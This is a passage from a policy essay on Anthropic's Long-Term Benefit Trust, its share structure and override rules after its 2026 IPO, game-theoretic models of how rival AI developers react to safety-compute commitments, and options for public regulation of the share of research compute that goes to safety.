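By 26 October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The members besides Shah were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist in a group that advises the US government on national security.

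Bernanke's appointment, announced in July, closely fits the comparison with monetary policy because he has done the job that Rogoff wrote about. As an academic he argued for inflation targets, and the Federal Reserve adopted a formal one while he was its chair. He knows why an official might need protection from the people who appointed him, and he has dealt with angry politicians during a crisis.

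But a central banker who cares a lot about inflation doesn't necessarily prioritize AI safety. Anthropic expects Bernanke to contribute mainly to its research on how AI is changing the economy. When he joined, he said that AI's potential is enormous "and so is the range of outcomes", which most people on either side of the debate could accept.

Rogoff's test of career and past statements works well for Christiano but reveals much less about the current trustees, none of whom built a career on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

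A trustee who owns no stock has one less reason to prefer speed, but the authority in the compute example was useful because it wanted a larger share of compute to go to safety than the developer did. A trustee with no stock and no strong view about safety would probably rely on the managers' advice and approve whatever share they preferred.

The trustees may care more about safety than their careers suggest. Fontaine and Stubbs know a good deal about dangerous technologies, and people sometimes become stricter once they are responsible for a risk. But if outsiders can't tell how much the trustees care about safety, Anthropic benefits less from appointing them.

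Another trustee's career raises a different concern. Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he became the company's first chief global affairs officer in August. He is clearly qualified for the job, and there is no evidence that he was lenient as a trustee. But trustees who know that the company might later offer them a senior position have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, especially since an executive's pay could be worth far more than a trustee's fee. A rule against taking such a job for a few years after leaving the trust would remove the temptation.

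Stubbs had a much weaker connection to Anthropic. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) notes that he had helped Harvard's arts and sciences faculty get access to leading AI models, including Anthropic's Claude.

### Five kinds of share

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public, and trading began on 19 November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offering price of $83.

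Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, and separates votes from money to an unusual degree.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
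| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The trust | Election and removal of the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share lets them decide nearly everything that stockholders vote on, including who fills the board seats that the trust doesn't fill. It carries no vote for the Class T directors. Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

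The trust and the founders together choose the whole board, and public investors choose directors only if the founders are deadlocked. This protects the trust from a wealthy outsider who buys up the stock. Anthropic's new shareholders can only complain or sell, whereas Unilever's shareholders could put pressure on Unilever over Ben & Jerry's.

Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from the rule that the committee nominating directors must be independent. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

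The Class F share would disappear only after five of the seven founders had left. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. The board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make a quick takeover harder. But the decisions that matter most will probably come while most of the founders are still there, before the trust is at its strongest.

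The founders have a lot of money at stake, even though each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. A founder who kept the pledge would have about $4 billion left, so a 1% rise in the share price would be worth $40 million to them. The founders may care far more about their mission than about another $40 million, but the trustees don't have to choose between the two.

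Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly" (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A safety team's share of compute is easier to cut than a pause because customers don't notice when the team loses its chips.

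### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's designers included a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. They expected most changes to happen by agreement between the trustees and the board or the other stockholders. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power, because Anthropic would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher.

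According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the threshold was 75% of the votes until November 2025, excluding the trust's own stock and some non-voting shares. There was another route, through majorities of the founders and of investors' preferred stock. Reports from before the share registration put the later threshold at 85%.

The rules are in the trust agreement. Loops found nothing in the company's charter of September 2026 that lets stockholders overrule the trust. The charter allows the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the trust agrees. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its registration in October, along with an agreement among the founders.

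Mowshowitz reads the registration as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That would be a major change, because outside investors would no longer hold that power.

A simple percentage threshold would now give the founders great power too, if their Class F share counted towards it. They would start with 50.1% of the votes, so to reach 85% they would need another 34.9 points from the remaining 49.9, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Public shareholders could not reach 85% without the founders, even if they all voted together.

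| Rule for overruling the trust | Who has to agree | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of votes, the earlier threshold | Holders of three quarters of the votes | Holders of just over 25% |
| 85% of votes, as later reported | Holders of 85% of the votes | Holders of just over 15% |
| 85% with Class F counted (hypothetical) | The founders and 70% of Class A votes | The founders, or just over 30% of Class A votes |
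| Founders and employees, as Mowshowitz reads it | The founders and enough employees | The founders, or enough employees |

Before the details were public, the post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. It argued that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It also granted that the trust could be powerless without anyone having sabotaged it, since even a well-meant agreement can easily fail to restrain people with enormous financial incentives.

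A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, withdrew part of the criticism. The trust agreement lets the company and some long-standing stockholders go to court to enforce the trust's terms, which had looked like a loophole. An independent person told the post's author that this is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. That seems right, but stockholders can sue if they think the trustees have neglected their interests, while a member of the public who thinks the trustees have neglected safety probably can't.

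The designers had a good reason for the failsafe. New institutions often have flaws, and five people who chose their own successors and could never be removed might do serious damage. Fried and Reiter agree that a right of removal makes such a body safer.

But their argument is mainly about investors, and it is strongest if investors have the override. If only the founders and employees can use it, investors have no protection from a reckless trust unless the founders side with them. The trust also has much less power over the founders, who include the chief executive it is supposed to hold to account.

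In the earlier model of an override, a cost of 0.005 was enough to stop the developer from overriding the authority if the authority's safety share was within ten percentage points of the one the developer preferred. With a quarter of that cost, the limit would fall to five points, so a chief executive who preferred 10% would accept at most 15%.

Overruling the trust would certainly do Anthropic some harm. The company has pointed to the trust for years as proof that it takes its mission seriously, and many employees joined because they believed it. If the founders had to ask those employees to vote against the trust, some would refuse and others would talk to the press. Voting against it would trouble outside investors less, so an override that needs employees' votes could be harder to use than one that needs only investors' votes.

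OpenAI's experience suggests the opposite. About 91% of its employees signed the letter against the board in 2023, enough to pass even an 85% threshold. Anthropic's employees also have stock to protect, and they can now check its value daily.

Rijo notes that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. This stops them from voting on Anthropic's future, but it also means that a safety researcher who resigns in protest and joins another developer loses a vote that could have helped protect the trust.

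How the founders would use an override depends on what they want at crunch time. In public, they have taken AI safety risks more seriously than most executives have. But Mowshowitz reads the registration as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also finds that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Founders who believed this would have a strong reason to resist a trust that moved chips from capabilities research to safety research during a race, even if they are sincere about safety today.

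Anthropic could strengthen the trust without making it impossible to remove. The Class T share already entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions. The company could extend that notice to any cut in safety research's share of compute, and also require the trustees' consent. The founders and employees could keep their override, but it would take effect six months after the vote. The company would lose six months of some capabilities research if the trustees had made a terrible mistake. But if they were right, safety researchers would keep their chips for a third of crunch time, and everyone outside the company would know that it was about to take them away.

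## Rival developers and public authority over all of them

When a developer lets a strict authority decide how much of its research goes to safety, its rivals might feel less pressure to compete and do more safety research, or they might see a chance to pull ahead. If they pull ahead, the authority could make that developer safer without making the world safer.

Appointing an agent with different goals to influence a rival is called strategic delegation. John Vickers showed in 1985 that a firm's owner can earn more by hiring a manager who isn't trying to maximise profit. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) works out which goals the owner should give the manager. If two firms compete on quantity, each owner should reward the manager for producing more than profit alone would justify, because the rival will expect the extra output and cut its own. If they compete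 on price, each owner should prefer a manager who is reluctant to undercut, because the rival will then keep its prices up too.

### One authority, two possible reactions

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each choose a safety share of 20% when the other does. The share that B prefers at crunch time now depends on what A does:

θ_B = 20% + m(s_A − 20%)

Here s_A is A's safety share and m measures how B reacts to it. A reacts to B in the same way. A catastrophe at one company would hurt the other, so each also gains 0.1 per unit of the other's safety share. A's payoff, leaving out any trust it earns from researchers and politicians, is

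−½(s_A − θ_A)² + 0.1s_B

A then appoints an authority that holds its share at 30%, and B can see this.

| Situation | A's share | B's share | Average share | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.0200 |
| Authority at A, m = ½ | 30% | 25% | 27.5% | 0.0222 |
| Authority at A, m = −½ | 30% | 15% | 22.5% | 0.0122 |

If m is ½, B moves some of its own compute from capabilities research to safety, and A gains from having appointed the authority. This could happen if B was hurrying mainly because it feared falling behind. If m is −½, B speeds up and A loses. B might do this because it now has a chance to lead the market, or because it can rely on the safety findings that A publishes.

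So the rival slows down if m is positive and speeds up if m is negative. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) gives the general version of this condition. If aggression by one firm makes aggression more profitable for its competitors, the firms' choices are strategic complements, and restraint by one encourages restraint by the others. If it makes aggression less profitable, the choices are strategic substitutes, and restraint by one encourages the others to push harder.

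With m = −½, the average safety share still rises, but that may not help much if most of the danger comes from the least careful developer. A would also have a reason to appoint an authority that cared less about safety than A itself did. A would do best if that authority held A's share at about 11%, because B would then raise its own share to about 24%. The average would fall to about 18%.

### Which reaction is more likely

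Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models developers that compete for a commercial prize, such as market leadership, while a catastrophe at any of them would ruin them all. A developer that survives but doesn't win the prize still keeps a business worth B. If one of N similar developers slows down a little, the others slow down too when

prize / B > N(N − 2)

The right side is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four. With only two, the rival always slows down. An extra month's lead raises its chance of winning most when the race is even, so an extra month is worth less once the rival is ahead. Being ahead also gives the rival more to lose from a catastrophe. If the prize is three times B and the rival's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, its incentive to save another month falls by about 14%.

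With four developers and the same prize, the effect reverses. If one slows down and the others' chances of winning rise from 25% to 30% each, their incentive to speed up grows by about 3%, because each is now a more serious contender. With three developers, Gan's baseline, the two effects exactly cancel for small changes.

In the baseline, larger changes do make the rivals slow down, but not by much. If one developer nearly stops capabilities research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three nearly stopped, the probability would fall to 6%, although the period of rapid progress would last 69 months instead of 18.

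Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that two firms may restrain each other without a regulator. In their model, the firms share a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Racing is the only stable outcome if this risk is low enough, and holding back is the only one if it is high enough. Either can be stable in between. A safety-weighted authority might be most useful in this middle range, by convincing the rival that the developer will hold back if the rival does.

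But Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. An authority that wanted to influence rivals would therefore need to let them check how much of its developer's research goes to safety, perhaps through embedded evaluators.

People may respond to the race itself as well as to profit. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a two-player race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players took more risks when they fell behind. If executives behave similarly, an authority that caused one company to fall behind could make its rivals more cautious, but make the company's own managers more reckless and more eager to get rid of the authority.

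### What the developers say

The developers mostly say they can't slow down alone. Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on (quoted in Qi 2026, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*).

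Gan's results suggest that this is too strong, because one developer's near-halt lowers the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. But that is only about a quarter of the reduction when every developer follows the same rule.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But a company that has to stop when it finds a danger has a reason not to find one, which is a good argument for having someone else look for dangers.

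Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In late July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

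The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. In an early count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

A company risks little by endorsing a slowdown that depends on everyone else, and the letter didn't commit anyone to a safety share. But its signers described the kind of problem a rule for all developers could solve. If each developer would accept a higher safety share provided the others did too, a public body could require it of all of them and so give them an outcome they want but can't reach alone.

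### A minimum share for everyone

Gan cites a 2024 paper by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that calls for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project wants minimum shares of compute for both customers and safety research that outsiders can inspect.

Requiring only a minimum amount of safety research might reduce risk less than supporters expect. Gan considers a rule that makes every developer devote 25% of all its compute to safety research, up from 5%, but lets it use the rest as it likes. Developers that are racing then put the remaining 75% into capabilities research and leave none for customers. The safety share of research compute rises from 9% to 25%, but the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. If the regulator also set everyone's capabilities research at the level best for the developers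 as a group, the probability would be 4.1%.

Real developers wouldn't abandon their customers, because customers pay them, which this model leaves out. A milder version of the result is still plausible, because a developer could meet the safety minimum by using chips that had been serving customers and keep racing just as fast. So a public body would want to limit capabilities research as well as set a minimum for safety.

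The limit might be easier to enforce, because cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, while outsiders have much more trouble telling safety research from capabilities research. So a public body could set the two figures, and an authority inside each developer, with access to the computer logs, could apply them day to day.

The type of rule matters too. Qi compares a minimum quality standard with a compulsory wait before release, in a model where the first company to release gains the most customers. A well-chosen standard leads to the best outcome for society, but the wait makes things worse. Suppose that both companies would release after twelve months of work, and a regulator imposes a three-month wait during which they can't change the model. They will submit their models after nine months and still release at twelve, having done three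 months' less work. Qi assumes that more development always makes a model safer, which is doubtful when developers are rushing to meet a deadline. But the example still gives regulators good reason to expect that developers will adjust whatever a rule leaves free.

### What the law covers now

None of the main laws on advanced AI in the EU, California, New York or Illinois specifies how a developer must divide its compute between capabilities and safety.

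The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, including testing the models against attack and reporting serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers cover the models but not the developers' research budgets.

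California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The New York law and a similar one in Illinois take effect in January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

A developer could use these laws to strengthen a promise by writing a minimum share for safety research into its published framework, since breaking the promise might then also break the law. But the developer writes the framework and can change it. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed document to comply with the law, and kept its detailed commitments in a policy that wasn't legally binding. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic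 spent on two hours of research compute in 2025.

The federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration finished the detailed framework in early August, after meeting the companies at the White House, but did not publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. The unpublished framework could include a clause about compute, but the order behind it is about access to models.

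On 29 September, five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan notes that it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

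The best-known proposals for a federal law would not fill this gap. OpenAI's proposal would require the government to evaluate models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the evaluators couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a release, but even this power would come too late for the government to decide how a developer uses its chips during research.

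### Licensed regulators and a central bank for AI

A regulator could struggle to keep up with developers that know far more about their own systems. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have suggested that governments decide what AI companies must achieve and license competing private regulators to work out how they should achieve it. The private regulators could pay enough to hire technical experts, and the government would only need to supervise the regulators.

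*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose whether to accept a licensed regulator's standards. Those that did would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, also argues for regulating whole companies instead of individual models, partly because models now change so often. Regulating whole companies would help control the share of research that goes to safety, since the regulator could examine research practices as well as products.

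However, a developer that can choose its regulator may choose a lenient one or, if it wants to race, none at all. It would accept a regulator only if it valued the protection from lawsuits more than the capabilities research it gave up. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among regulators, but at crunch time a developer might value a few months' lead more than any legal protection.

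Deciding how to pay the regulators is also difficult. *Both eyes open* (2023) models AI companies that see how hard a private regulator is working before deciding how safe to be. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, a diligent regulator earns nothing because its companies behave well to avoid being caught. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught. For the safety share, a government could check for such misses by auditing some of the same computer logs itself.

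Few people have proposed an AI regulator modelled on a central bank. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, came fairly close in a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The AI Power Paradox*. They suggested a "Geotechnology Stability Board", inspired by the international bodies that oversee the financial system. But they wanted it to contain global threats from AI, not to set research budgets.

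An authority modeled more closely on a central bank would have instrument independence. A legislature could set the goal, such as giving safety at least 30% of research compute over crunch time, and an independent board could adjust each developer's minimum every quarter to meet it. A levy on compute could fund the board, so that neither a hostile legislature nor the developers could easily cut off its money. Long, staggered terms would make it harder to replace all the members at once.

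In the United States, those terms might have little effect. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the board's members at will, and putting the job inside the Federal Reserve might not protect them either.

### Regulators who depend on developers

Any public regulator would depend on the companies for much of its knowledge. Under OpenAI's plan, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop its tests with the companies it was testing. Khan observes that evaluators need access to models, up-to-date methods and skilled staff, and that the government currently lacks all three. The government could build up these resources itself, but relying on the developers is quicker.

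This makes capture likely, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Capture can happen without corruption. If most of the people who understand a developer's computer logs work for developers, used to work for them or hope to, the regulator may accept a generous definition of safety research without anyone telling it to. Khan recommends public consultation before a regulator changes binding rules. That would help, but a consultation lasting several months is slow for a crunch time of 18 months.

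Large developers may welcome a strict rule if it hurts smaller competitors more. A company with huge reserves of compute can devote 30% of its research to safety more easily than one that is struggling to catch up. Applying the minimum only to the most advanced developers would reduce this problem, though regulators would have to keep revising the list of developers it covers.

A national rule also does not cover foreign developers, so a country that adopts one still has to consider how rivals abroad will react. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China in which each country would regulate its own companies and let the other verify the results. They report that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in data centres large enough for countries to declare and inspect. Counting chips is therefore realistic, but finding out what research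 they are used for would require much more intrusive inspections.

### When the government wants something else

A government may want fast AI progress as much as a developer does, whether for economic growth, for military power or to stay ahead of China. Giving that government control of the safety share would then be no safer than leaving it with the developer.

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (abstract on LexBlog), the legal scholar Andrew Muchin Goldblatt contrasts this refusal with the conduct of OpenAI, which has more elaborate mission controls but did not visibly resist the government's demands. He attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leaders, not to its corporate structure.

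That is only one confrontation, and a company can't rely on always having stubborn leaders. But a safety authority inside a developer would face the same pressure, because a government that urgently wanted a new military system could threaten the whole company until its executives found a way around the authority.

In the second case, in June, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, from public access. The Center for American Progress calls this use of export controls unprecedented. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order came on 12 June and the models returned on 1 July.

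The government may have had good security reasons, since Mythos was unusually capable at hacking. The order shows that a government can stop a leading developer's product quickly without a new law. But officials applied it to one company, used a power meant for exports, and reversed the decision within three weeks. Rivals and researchers could not have predicted the order, so it gave them no reason to expect more restraint from anyone. Like other controls on release, it did not restrict Anthropic's research budget.

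Between February and June, the government went from wanting fewer restrictions on AI to wanting more. A public body that answered to the same officials could raise the safety share after a frightening incident and lower it when a foreign rival caught up. A legislature could reduce this danger by letting the body raise a developer's safety share but not push it below the level chosen by the developer's own authority. A president who wanted faster development could still threaten the company, but without the regulator's help.
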